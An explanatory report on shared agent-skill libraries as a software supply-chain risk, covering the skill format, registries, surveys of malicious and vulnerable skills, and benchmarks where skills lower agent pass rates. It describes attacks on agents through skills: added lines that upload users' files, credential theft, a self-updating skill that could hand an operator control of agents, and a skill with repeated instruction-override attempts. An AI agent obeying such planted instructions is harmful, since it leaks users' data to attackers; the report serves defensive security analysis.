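# Shared skill libraries for AI agents as a supply-chain risk

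## Agent skills and how an agent loads them from a library

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to do one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or changing the layout of a database. Many people use skills they did not write, which they install from a skill library, a collection that one or more agents draw from. A popular skill in a shared library can reach many thousands of agents. If its instructions are malicious, insecure or wrong, the fault can affect every agent that loads it. Software engineers have long dealt with the same problem in shared code and call it supply-chain risk.

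An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions. The model reads the request, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way inside a programmer's project, editing source files and running tests. They start with broad general knowledge about programming, and skills supply the knowledge they lack about a particular company, such as how it names its database columns or what its engineers check before a release.

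### What a skill folder contains

On disk a skill is an ordinary folder. The one file it must contain is SKILL.md, a text file that opens with a short header and continues with instructions for the agent. Here is an invented example for a coding task:

```
---
name: database-migration
description: Change the structure of the project's database.
  Use when a task adds, renames or removes a table or column.
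---

# Database migration

1. Read references/naming.md before choosing any names.
2. Write the change as a new numbered file in migrations/.
   Never edit an old one.
3. Run scripts/check_migration.py on the new file and fix
   whatever it reports.
4. Apply the change to the test database and run all tests.
```

The lines between the dashes form the header. API Evangelist lists six fields for it. Every skill needs a name and a description, while license, compatibility, metadata and allowed tools are optional. The header has no separate field for a version, an author or a signature, though an author can put such details under metadata. Free text follows the header.

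This folder would also hold the two files that the instructions mention, a page of house rules and a small checking program. Such extra files are optional under the Agent Skills *Specification*, as are the usual subfolder names `scripts/`, `references/` and `assets/`. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains why skills bundle code. A language model can sort a list by writing it out again word by word, but an ordinary sorting program uses far less computation and gives the same result every time. Anthropic's example is a PDF skill with a Python script that extracts all the form fields from a document.

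### How the agent loads a skill

A model can process only as much text at one time as fits in its context window. Loading hundreds of skills in full would fill much of that window with instructions irrelevant to the user's request. Agents therefore load skills in stages, a design that Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. The standard's home page, Agent Skills, names the stages discovery, activation and execution.

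The agent's software first looks for skill folders in the user's directory and in the project the agent is working on. If two skills have the same name, existing products let the project's version override the user's, according to the Agent Skills guide for makers of agents. The guide recommends logging a warning when this happens. It also cautions that a project's skills come from its code repository, which may be untrusted. A programmer who opens a stranger's repository can pick up the stranger's skills along with the code.

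At startup, the discovery stage, the software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. For the invented skill, it copies the few lines of the header and leaves the four numbered steps on disk.

Suppose the user now types, "Add a last-login date to the customer table." The model compares the request with the descriptions it has, selects `database-migration` as a match, and reads the full SKILL.md into its context window, a step called activation. According to Anthropic, Claude opens the file with the same command-line tool it uses for everything else. A user can also call a skill without the model selecting it, by typing the skill's name after a slash, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. When a library is too large for every description to fit in the context window,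 a separate component called the skill retriever first narrows it down to a few candidates.

In the execution stage, the agent carries out the steps and opens further files as it needs them. Here it would read `naming.md`, write the new migration file, run the checking script, apply the change and start the tests. Anthropic's PDF skill has its form-filling advice in a separate file, so Claude doesn't have to open it if the task involves no form.

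A skill's text starts to act as instructions at two points. The description takes effect at startup and is present in every session, even when the task is unrelated to the skill. When the skill is activated, its body also enters the context window with the user's request, and the model treats the steps in it as directions to follow. Developers try to keep an agent from obeying instructions in text it reads only for information, such as a bug report, but the agent is meant to follow the instructions in a skill.

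An agent can run a script without loading its code into the context window, as it does with the Python program in the PDF skill, so a script may run before any person or model on the user's side has read it. The agent starts the script from the command line, and an operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the account that launched it. On a developer's laptop, that is usually the developer's own account. Unless the agent works in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) or stops to ask for approval, `check_migration.py` could open any file the developer can open, use access keys stored on the machine and connect to the internet.

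The skill format does little to limit this. Its `allowed-tools` field in effect pre-approves the tools it lists for the agent to use with the skill, but it does not restrict what a script does once it is running. Willison (2025) noted in *Agent Skills*, a blog post written the day after the format became an open standard, that the field was experimental and that support for it could vary between agents. At launch, Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others before use, paying particular attention to bundled scripts, the outside code they depend on, and any instruction to contact an external network address.

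### Tools, MCP servers, packages and prompts

A tool is a single action that an agent can take, with defined inputs and outputs, such as running a command or querying a database. A skill, which performs no action itself, is guidance on which tools to use, in what order, and what to check afterwards.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a running program that offers tools and data to agents. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to the systems that store data. A company such as Shopify or Atlassian can run a server that lets agents use its product. In the database example, a server might provide the connection and a tool for sending commands, while the skill contains the organization's rules for changing a table. In Anthropic's products, a plugin is a bundle of skills, connections and other extensions that people can share as one unit.

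On November 24, 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which a server supplies skills along with its tools. The feature is on by default for individual subscribers on three paid plans, and Team customers get it once an administrator enables it. The skills update when the server does, and users don't install them separately. This saves work and keeps the instructions consistent with the tools they describe. It also removes the installation step, when a careful user might have read the instructions, and lets the instructions change without any action by the user. Because a server can tailor skills to an account or organization, a reviewer who inspects one customer's copy may not be seeing what another customer's agent receives.

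A skill's behavior depends on how a model interprets prose, whereas a software package's behavior follows from its code. An ordinary prompt is also prose, but a user writes it for the current conversation and usually knows what it contains. A skill stays on disk, often comes from someone the user has never met, and can be loaded into a conversation when the agent decides to use it.

### From Voyager to a shared standard

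Skill libraries predate the current skill format. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager wrote its own skills as programs, and saved one only after GPT-4, in a separate call, judged that the program had achieved its goal in the game. When Voyager faced a new task, it searched the saved programs for ones with matching descriptions. Today's shared libraries contain skills by many authors, and the skill format does not require a comparable test.

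Anthropic launched agent skills in October 2025. They came out of work on Claude Code, which handled general tasks well but often lacked the procedures that real business work requires. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills within weeks and wrote software to load them into competing agents. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny", readable in a few minutes, but also "quite heavily under-specified". OpenAI added skills to its Codex documentation within two days. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code.

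On October 22, 2026, Anthropic transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had set up with Block and OpenAI the year before. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced the standard as one of four new projects, alongside contributions from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain it, formally as individuals. Anthropic gave away the name, logo, website and code repositories, so the transfer changed who decides on the format but made nobody responsible for the skills written in it. At that point, security guidance for people who write and install skills was an item on a proposed roadmap.

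### Registries and the number of skills

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own article on the transfer, connects both numbers to a single registry, skills.sh, which had listed a million skills in seven months. The average is about 280 installations per skill, but the figures don't show how unevenly installations are distributed or how often anyone used a skill after installing it. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source program office (GW OSPO), reported a higher count in August: community directories had indexed about 1.9 million public skills on GitHub. Neither count includes the libraries that companies keep private.

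A registry is a service where people publish, search for and install skills. Andrew Qu, chief of software at the web-hosting company Vercel, built skills.sh, and according to Anthropic's interview with him, people who are not developers wrote some of its most popular skills. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* shows that users can install a skill with one command naming a repository and its owner. The site has separate sections for official skills and audits. By default, the installer puts the skill in the current project, where it becomes part of the code that colleagues share. Such a registry has considerable influence over which skills people find, even though other people write and maintain them.

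Company libraries can be stricter. Jones describes how employees at the marketing agency Brainlabs submit skills for human review before the company distributes them to its agents. At Block, engineers share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills for jobs such as code review and incident response, and use them with at least four agents. When reviewers at BetterFutureLabs find a recurring problem that the firm's code-review skill missed, they correct the skill and send the new version to everyone, so a mistaken correction would spread just as quickly.

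### Skills as a software supply chain

A software supply chain consists of the people who write a program's parts, the outside packages it includes, the registries that host those packages, and the tools that build and install the program. Modern programs often include hundreds of packages written by strangers. Users depend on every link in this chain but inspect few of them, so one compromised or broken package can do damage in many places at once.

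Skills already have chains of this sort. The GW OSPO essay's author, who teaches a graduate course on AI in engineering research, published a skill for reviewing scientific writing, and other people made more than a hundred forks, or derived copies. Duncan Brown, a physicist and vice president for research at Syracuse University, adapted one for physics papers and kept a file recording what had changed and why. Keeping such a record is good practice, but it is voluntary. A skill can also depend on ordinary packages through its scripts, and on outside documents that expire. Its author may lose interest and stop maintaining it. A skill thus has the weaknesses of the software supply chain, plus some that come from being written in natural language.

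A computer will often reject faulty code or crash while running it, which alerts the programmer, but an agent given a faulty instruction may carry it out. GW OSPO gives the example of a skill, written by Brown, that builds research budgets from a university's current rates and its sponsors' rules. Once those rates expire, such a skill keeps producing well-formatted budgets under last year's rules, with no sign that anything is wrong.

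Skills are also harder to test, because the same SKILL.md can run on dozens of agents with different models, and each may interpret a vague sentence differently. A skill that worked for its author may therefore fail for someone else, or for the author after a change of model, even if the file hasn't changed.

Readers also can't easily tell from a skill's text what an instruction could make an agent do. One sentence can lead the agent to use any of its tools, including its access to email, files or a company's servers, whereas a package's behavior is determined by its code. Anthropic warned at launch that malicious skills could direct Claude to leak data or take unintended actions, and attackers have since put harmful skills into public registries.

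Far more people can read plain language than code, and anyone can understand the four steps of the invented database skill in a few seconds. But skills are meant for people who know less than the author, and according to GW OSPO's essay, the central difficulty is that users cannot evaluate what they could not have worked out for themselves. A newcomer to databases can follow the rule against editing old migration files without knowing whether it suits the project.

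## Malicious, vulnerable, incorrect and misapplied skills, and how common they are

Published figures for the share of bad skills in public registries range from 0.16% to 46.8%, mostly because people count different things under similar names. It therefore helps to separate the kinds of bad skill before comparing the figures.

A malicious skill is written or altered to harm its user. A vulnerable skill is written in good faith but exposes its user to attack or data loss. An incorrect skill gives wrong or outdated instructions for the tasks it is meant to cover. A misapplied skill is sound for some tasks, but an agent has loaded it for one it does not fit.

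The invented `database-migration` skill could have any of the four problems. It is malicious if a stranger adds a line that sends the customer table to their own server. It is vulnerable if its author tells the agent to write the database password into every command, because the password then ends up in log files. It is incorrect if its author puts the tests before the change, because the tests then pass without touching the new column. The skill as printed is misapplied if an agent loads it in a project whose software generates its own migration files, because a handwritten one would conflict with them.

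A skill can have more than one of these problems, and a malicious skill often does the job it advertises. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The copy's text was 98.3% identical to the original, and its slides would have looked normal to the user, but three added lines made it upload the user's files to a stranger's server.

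### Semantic correctness

A skill s is semantically correct for a task t, written C(s, t), if following the skill's instructions in the task's actual environment produces what the task requires. The environment includes the project's library versions, file layout and house rules, so the same skill may be correct for "Add a last-login date to the customer table" in one project and incorrect in another.

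A skill is incorrect when C(s, t) is false for some task t that its description claims to cover. It is misapplied when an agent loads it for a task outside those claims and C(s, t) is false for that task, although the skill works for others. For example, a skill described as "Use for any database change" is incorrect because that claim is false. If the description instead says "Use in projects with numbered migration files", the claim may be true, and the fault then lies with whatever chose the skill for another kind of project. The author has to rewrite an incorrect skill but may not need to edit a misapplied one.

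The definition of an incorrect skill assumes that the agent follows the skill's instructions. If a model skips the last step and leaves the database unchanged, the task has failed, but that doesn't make the skill incorrect. Vague wording makes it harder to tell whether the skill or the model is at fault, because models can act on the same instructions differently and all arguably follow them.

### Hard cases

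A skill that deploys a website may have to read a file of cloud credentials to log in, and credential thieves read the same files. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for skills that send the credentials to an outside address, rather than treating access alone as evidence of malice. By that test the deployment skill is not malicious, but it could still be vulnerable, depending on what it does with the key. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk classed a skill as handling credentials improperly if it has the agent print a key or embed it in a generated command. They recommend keeping keys in environment files or a credentials vault. A deployment skill that stores its key this way, and passes it only to the cloud provider, belongs to none of the four kinds.

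Intent is harder to judge when a skill leaves part of its behavior to be decided later. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a skill that runs every few hours and can replace its own instructions with new ones from the website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could use it to take control of the agents of 1.5 million users. They present no evidence that the operator has done so, so the skill counts as vulnerable rather than malicious. It would become malicious if the operator published harmful instructions, even though users had installed nothing new. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, says the scanner marks a skill as malicious only on strong proof. It marks cases like this one as suspicious, because the behavior could be innocent "depending on context not available to the scanner".

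A skill that was right can stop working when a library changes version. Suppose it tells the agent to call a function that version 5 of the library no longer has. Although the skill file hasn't changed, C(s, t) is now false in every project that has upgraded and still true in those that kept version 4. If the skill claims to cover the library in general, it has become incorrect. If its description limits it to version 4, it is still sound, and an agent that loads it in a version 5 project has misapplied it. Stating version numbers therefore protects users from one kind of error, provided that something reads the numbers before the skill is loaded.

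Finally, a skill may competently do harm that its user wants done, such as breaking into other people's websites. It harms third parties rather than its user, so it is not malicious in the sense used here and poses no supply-chain risk to the person who installed it. If it works, it is also semantically correct. A registry may still have good reason to ban it.

Scanners cannot easily make this distinction. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their scanner flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, whose legitimate work includes probing systems and reading keys. They advise treating those flags as a reason for manual review. A harmful skill can also pose as a safety tool. One in the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, contained five separate attempts to override the agent's other instructions.

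### Two surveys of the same registries

Yi Liu is the first author of both "in the wild" papers, which cover the same two registries a month apart. The registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, index skills from public GitHub repositories without requiring a security review.

In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills. They discarded duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, skills not in English, and 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. A rule-based scanner then searched each skill for suspect patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address, while a second set of filters looked for hidden text, embedded keys and attempts to manipulate the agent. The scanner, the filters or both flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, read each flagged skill and gave a verdict. Of the 31,132 skills,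 8,126 (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

That paper uses "vulnerability" more broadly than the definitions above, to cover code meant to do harm, careless code, and patterns that are merely dangerous, such as access to more files than a skill needs. The authors state that their pipeline cannot reliably tell these apart. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most frequent pattern was an outside package with no fixed version number. The authors rate this as low severity because it usually reflects poor habits, though it can let in a hostile update. They deliberately oversampled rare patterns, so the counts don't carry over to the registries as a whole. The odds of a finding were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for those with only instructions.

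To estimate the pipeline's error, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its output, and settled their disagreements with a third researcher. They judged 63 of the skills vulnerable. The pipeline caught 52 of these, missed 11, and flagged 8 others that the researchers considered benign. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 86.7%, and its recall, the share of vulnerable skills it caught, was 82.5%. Three runs of the language model over the same candidates gave identical verdicts 94.5% of the time. Allowing for these errors and this variation, the authors put the true rate of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%. The labels were also uncertain, since the two researchers had at first disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills, mostly because the code could be read as either a legitimate function or an attack.

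In their January 2026 survey, Liu, Chen and colleagues looked only for malicious skills. They searched 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran every candidate in a sealed environment baited with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic, system calls and changes to files. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two of the researchers independently examined each one and confirmed it as malicious only if both judged it at least probably so. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original 98,380.

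A single actor was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. These 85 came from one template, shared 26 identical lines, and each impersonated a different brand. The other 72 make up about 0.07% of the collection. The total of 157 is useful for a registry counting the files it needs to delete, but it greatly overstates how many people are attacking skill users.

However, 157 is too low as a count of malicious skills. Few of the confirmed cases are likely to be mistakes, since the method has 99.6% precision on a labelled test set and the registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of being notified. But when the authors reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, they found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second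 runs, so nobody observed what that code would have done. The authors call their count a lower bound, and the evidence doesn't show how much higher the true number is.

The two surveys disagree most sharply over malice. Besides the overall 26.1%, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That is more than thirty times the rate that the sandbox runs confirmed a month later. Some of the difference must be attacks that lay dormant in the sandbox. But the high-severity patterns include reading credential files and collecting keys from the computer's settings, which an honest deployment skill may also do. The later paper also criticises the earlier one for being unable to separate malicious intent from developers' mistakes, so the 5.2% is better treated as a list of skills to investigate.

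### Snyk's and JFrog's counts

Snyk's audit, published on February 5, 2026, examined a different registry, ClawHub, which hosts skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent that often has access to its owner's accounts and files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned all 3,984 skills that had ever appeared there, using fixed rules and language models that checked each skill against a set of security policies. They found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and a problem of any severity in 1,467 (36.82%). They then read flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 (1.9% of those scanned) were malicious.

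The team did not have time to read every flagged skill, so 76 is an undercount. They counted copies of one skill under different authors or names separately, and here too a single party generated more than 40 skills that followed one pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out.

Snyk's report, like this one, distinguishes malicious skills from vulnerable ones. Its most common finding on ClawHub, in 17.7% of skills, was that a skill reads outside content, such as web pages or forum posts, where an attacker could plant instructions to the agent. Most of these skills are not malicious. Snyk (2026) nevertheless announced the audit under a headline that included the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads". That figure counts every skill with any finding and is about nineteen times the number confirmed as malicious.

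The error estimate deserves some caution. The detectors for critical problems caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. But Snyk had found those malicious skills by checking what its own scanner flagged, so the high catch rate is weak evidence about malicious skills the scanner missed. Popular skills are also an easy test for false alarms.

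JFrog, which sells software for managing code packages, found 969 malicious skills across ClawHub and Skills.sh, the largest count among these sources. The figure comes from its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), and excludes many false positives that its researchers filtered out. JFrog announced it on May 20, 2026, in *AI Governance Fails as Software Supply Chain Attacks Hit Record Highs*. The two registries listed about 105,000 skills between them in March. If JFrog searched a collection of roughly that size, it classed just under 1% of them as malicious, but this is a rough comparison because different people made the two counts at different times.

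These counts depend heavily on when the scan is run, because attackers publish in bulk and registries delete in bulk. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a single campaign in February that affected at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, more than JFrog's total for two marketplaces. Depending on the week, a scan could miss most of a campaign or catch nearly all of it.

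### How many flags survive a look at the repository

By March 2026, registries were publishing their own scan results. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) doubted that nearly half of any registry could be malicious, so in *Context Matters* they collected 238,180 distinct skills from the three registries and GitHub to find out what the flags meant.

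Much of the gap between registries came from the scanners. Cisco's open-source scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills on ClawHub and 14.0% of those on Skills.sh. A classifier the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%, respectively, so the choice of scanner changed the result more than the choice of registry did.

The scanners also disagreed about which skills were bad. Five of them had checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of those skills, but only one flagged 6,032 of them, and all five flagged 33. Rivera, Appel and Paz, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found a similar pattern in 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub, where three families of scanner agreed on 0.69%. Their dataset is about disagreement between scanners, and they decline to use it to estimate how many skills are malicious.

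Scanners usually check a skill by itself. Holzbauer and colleagues reasoned that the surrounding software project might explain behavior that otherwise looks suspicious. For example, a skill that handles login keys makes more sense inside a project for managing login keys. They took the skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as high risk, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. They sampled 3,000 pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with excerpts from the project's documentation and code, and judged whether the skill and the project served the same purpose and whether the project looked malicious.

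Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. About 72% of the skills had at least a moderate match with the subject of their repository. The registries' percentages are therefore hard to defend as measures of how many skills are malicious, since even skills that two scanners had rated high risk mostly came from projects that looked ordinary.

The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and the cleared ones may still be unsafe. The sample also leaves out ClawHub, which hosts skill files itself and so offers no repository to inspect. ClawHub had the 46.8% rate, and Snyk had found its 76 malicious skills there, but the study doesn't show how many of ClawHub's flags were false.

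The criterion is also narrow. To stay on the list, a skill had to match its repository, and the repository as a whole had to look suspicious without being a security tool. The criterion could therefore miss a harmful skill inserted into a respectable project, or a close copy of a good skill with a few lines added. Two researchers examined 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 18, the true rate of bad cases could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

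The same study found that 121 listed skills pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose addresses a stranger could have registered again and filled with new contents. No scan of a skill's text would reveal this weakness. The most popular of those skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names and told the registries.

### Which figure answers which question

The table compares the main results. Dates refer to the data, except for JFrog, where only the announcement date is given.

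| Source | What the researchers counted | Result | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | Skills with at least one risky pattern | 26.1% of 31,132 | How many skills are malicious, vulnerable or merely risky |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | Skills that two reviewers confirmed after a sandbox run | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | The least number of malicious skills in two registries |
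| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | Skills with a critical finding | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) | How many ClawHub skills need urgent review |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | The least number of malicious skills on ClawHub |
| JFrog, May 2026 | Malicious skills after removal of false positives | 969 | How many malicious skills one company identified in two registries |
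| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | Skills flagged by the registries' scanners | 46.8%, 23% and 6% | How often those scanners raise an alarm |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | Flagged skill–repository pairs that still looked suspicious | 15 of 2,887 (0.52%) | How many alarms remain after a look at the project |

Even the best of these rates is only a rough guide to the chance of installing a malicious skill, because each counts an unused skill the same as one with thousands of installations. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but it saw malicious skills elsewhere with large download counts, which attackers can inflate.

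None of the figures shows how common incorrect skills are, because every team was looking for security threats, and a skill can give bad advice without being one. Liu, Chen and colleagues came closest to testing skills in use. They ran more than four thousand, but recorded connections and file changes rather than whether the results were correct. Their tests caught a malicious calculator skill that gave a stranger control of the user's machine, but would have missed one whose only fault was wrong answers.

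To count incorrect skills, researchers would need a set of tasks for each skill, a realistic environment to run them in, and a verifier (a program that decides whether the result is acceptable). The rate they found would still depend on the tasks they chose. Researchers have measured how often agents fail test tasks with a skill loaded, but this failure rate is not the share of a registry's skills that are incorrect. Misapplied skills can't be counted in a registry, because a skill is misapplied only when an agent loads it for the wrong task.

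## How relevant skills cause agents to fail

A skill written without malice can still make an agent fail. The agent may follow a detail in the skill that is wrong for the task, even when the skill's author knows the subject well and its description closely matches the task. To detect this, researchers compare an agent's results on the same task with and without the skill.

### Average effects

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., February 2026) compared agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, using seven models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The agents attempted the tasks without skills and with curated skills, which people had written and reviewed for that type of problem. Five of the models also tried writing their own skills before starting. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, while self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 percentage points compared with using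 no skills.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate, but on 16 of the 84 tasks agents did worse with them than with none. On one of these, a taxonomy-merging task, the pass rate fell by 39.3 points. Gains also varied by field, from 51.9 points in healthcare down to 4.5 in software engineering, where models' training already covers much of what a skill could contain.

The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The average pass rate was 16.6 points higher with skills, almost the same gain as before. Pass rates fell on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task was run 54 times with skills and 54 times without, so the largest drop is a difference of four passing runs, and chance may explain many of the 13 drops.

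The team also read the records of paired runs on tasks where the model performed worse with skills, and found recurring problems. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, as on a task about adaptive cruise control. Others replaced an approach the model handled better on its own, or committed the model to a tool it could not debug. The researchers attribute these problems to skills that present one correct procedure without saying when it applies or what to do if it proves too demanding.

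### Public skills for software engineering

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested software engineering skills and found almost no average benefit. They paired each of 98 public skills with a real project on GitHub. A language model then derived ten tasks from each skill's own contents and wrote tests for them. Agents did every task once with the skill and once without it, in four combinations: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi-K2.6, and Claude Code with Kimi-K2.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect of the skill on one task is

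d = 100 × (share of tests passed with the skill − share passed without it)

Over 3,920 pairs of runs, d averaged 0.34 points, a rise from 76.59% to 76.93%. That is a very small gain for tasks made to suit the skills.

By the researchers' statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. A test at the 5% level can flag up to about five of 98 skills by chance alone, so a label of "helpful" or "harmful" means little for a skill with a small effect. Two larger effects are harder to attribute to chance. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised scores by 17.7 points, largely because it led agents to use the library instead of writing their own substitute. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python, `asyncio-patterns`, lowered scores by 17.0 points overall and by at least 16 in each of the four combinations.

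Scores on single tasks often changed far more than the averages did. In 240 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 50 points, and 118 of these were losses. Some of this must be ordinary variation, since agents don't work identically each time and each condition had only one run. But in 39 of the 118 losses, the agent's output was missing or in the wrong place, according to the tests.

In one of these cases, a skill that closely matched the task caused the agent to fail. The task was to add four reusable workflows, files that automate jobs such as testing, to a folder named `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 tests. The skill `github-actions-templates` contained a template for this kind of workflow, and the template's first line gave its location as `.github/workflows/`. With the skill loaded, the agent wrote its files under that folder instead and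 failed 14 of the 16 tests.

GitHub runs workflows from the location given in the template, so that location would have been right in most projects. Han and colleagues think the agent copied it because the rest of the template fitted the task so well. Two other tasks failed in the same way with that model, although the skill had no significant effect across all four combinations.

Skills also cost money when they make an agent read and write more, because model providers usually bill by the token (a word fragment). According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of SWE-Skills-Bench recorded increases in token use of up to 451%, or about five and a half times as many tokens as without the skill.

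### When the agent must find the skill itself

In both benchmarks, somebody had already matched the skill to the task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, took this help away in stages. They collected 34,198 public skills and had agents attempt 84 tasks from SkillsBench, three times in each condition. These are the pass rates for two of their three models:

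| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with others from the collection | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Whatever the agent finds in the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Whatever the agent finds once the curated skills are gone | 38.4% | 19.7% |
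| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude lost most of the benefit while the curated skills were still in the collection. With other skills mixed in, it loaded all of the curated ones in only 31% of runs. When the collection no longer included the curated skills, Claude did only 3 points better than with no skills at all.

Qwen3.5 scored slightly lower with skills than without, as did the third model, Kimi K2.5 (19.8% against 21.8%). Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that weaker models waste effort on unhelpful skills that Claude ignores. This is plausible, but the differences, about two runs in 252 for Qwen and five for Kimi, are too small to establish that the skills did harm. There is much stronger evidence that the skills stopped helping.

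Skills from a general collection can still help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no skills made for them, retrieved skills raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4%. The rate reached 65.5% when the agent first attempted the task and then rewrote the skills to fit. On SkillsBench, the same rewriting did not help Claude once the curated skills were removed, so rewriting seems to depend on having useful skills to start from.

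### Tracing a failure to a skill

Pass rates can show that a skill hurts an agent's performance, but not how. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues published a study of the causes. They compared pairs of runs that differed only in the skill, keeping the task, project files, verifier, model (Claude Opus 4.6) and agent software (OpenCode) the same. If the agent failed with the skill being examined but passed in a reference run, with a different skill or none, the researchers took this as evidence against the examined skill.

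They drew their tasks from early versions of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, 574 in all. To obtain more skills, they searched two public registries for ones resembling those in the benchmarks. An embedding model turned each skill's name and description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

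cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors for two skill descriptions point the same way and near 0 when the descriptions have little in common. For each benchmark skill, the researchers kept up to five public skills that scored at least 0.7 and let the agent choose whether to load them. Because the score compares only descriptions, a public skill could pass the threshold whatever its instructions were like.

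With up to six skills per task, the design allowed 20,664 comparisons: 3,444 between a skill and no skill, and 17,220 between two skills. The runs produced 665 candidate cases. The researchers discarded duplicates, cases with too little evidence, and cases where the verifier had probably rejected acceptable work. They then examined the rest by hand and confirmed 307. The agent failed the task in 125 of these and succeeded at a much higher cost in the other 182.

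The evidence against the skill is stronger in some of the 125 failures than in others. In 38 of them, the agent passed the same task with no skill, so the skill appears to have caused the failure. In the other 87, the agent passed with a different skill. The researchers used the no-skill comparison whenever both comparisons were available, so in most of the 87 the agent had probably failed without a skill too. In those cases, the skill being examined may simply not have helped, while the other skill supplied what the agent lacked.

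### What went wrong in the 125 failures

Dong and colleagues gave each failure one cause:

| Cause | Failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in implementing the task | 86 (68.8%) | Used a wrong method, value or format (46), left out something required (36), or got stuck in the skill's procedure (4) |
| Output in the wrong place | 24 (19.2%) | Built something plausible but saved or connected it where the task had not asked |
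| Mismatched environment | 13 (10.4%) | Relied on software or settings that the verifier did not share, or that did not work |
| Skill applied to the wrong kind of task | 2 (1.6%) | Took its idea of the job from a skill meant for other work |

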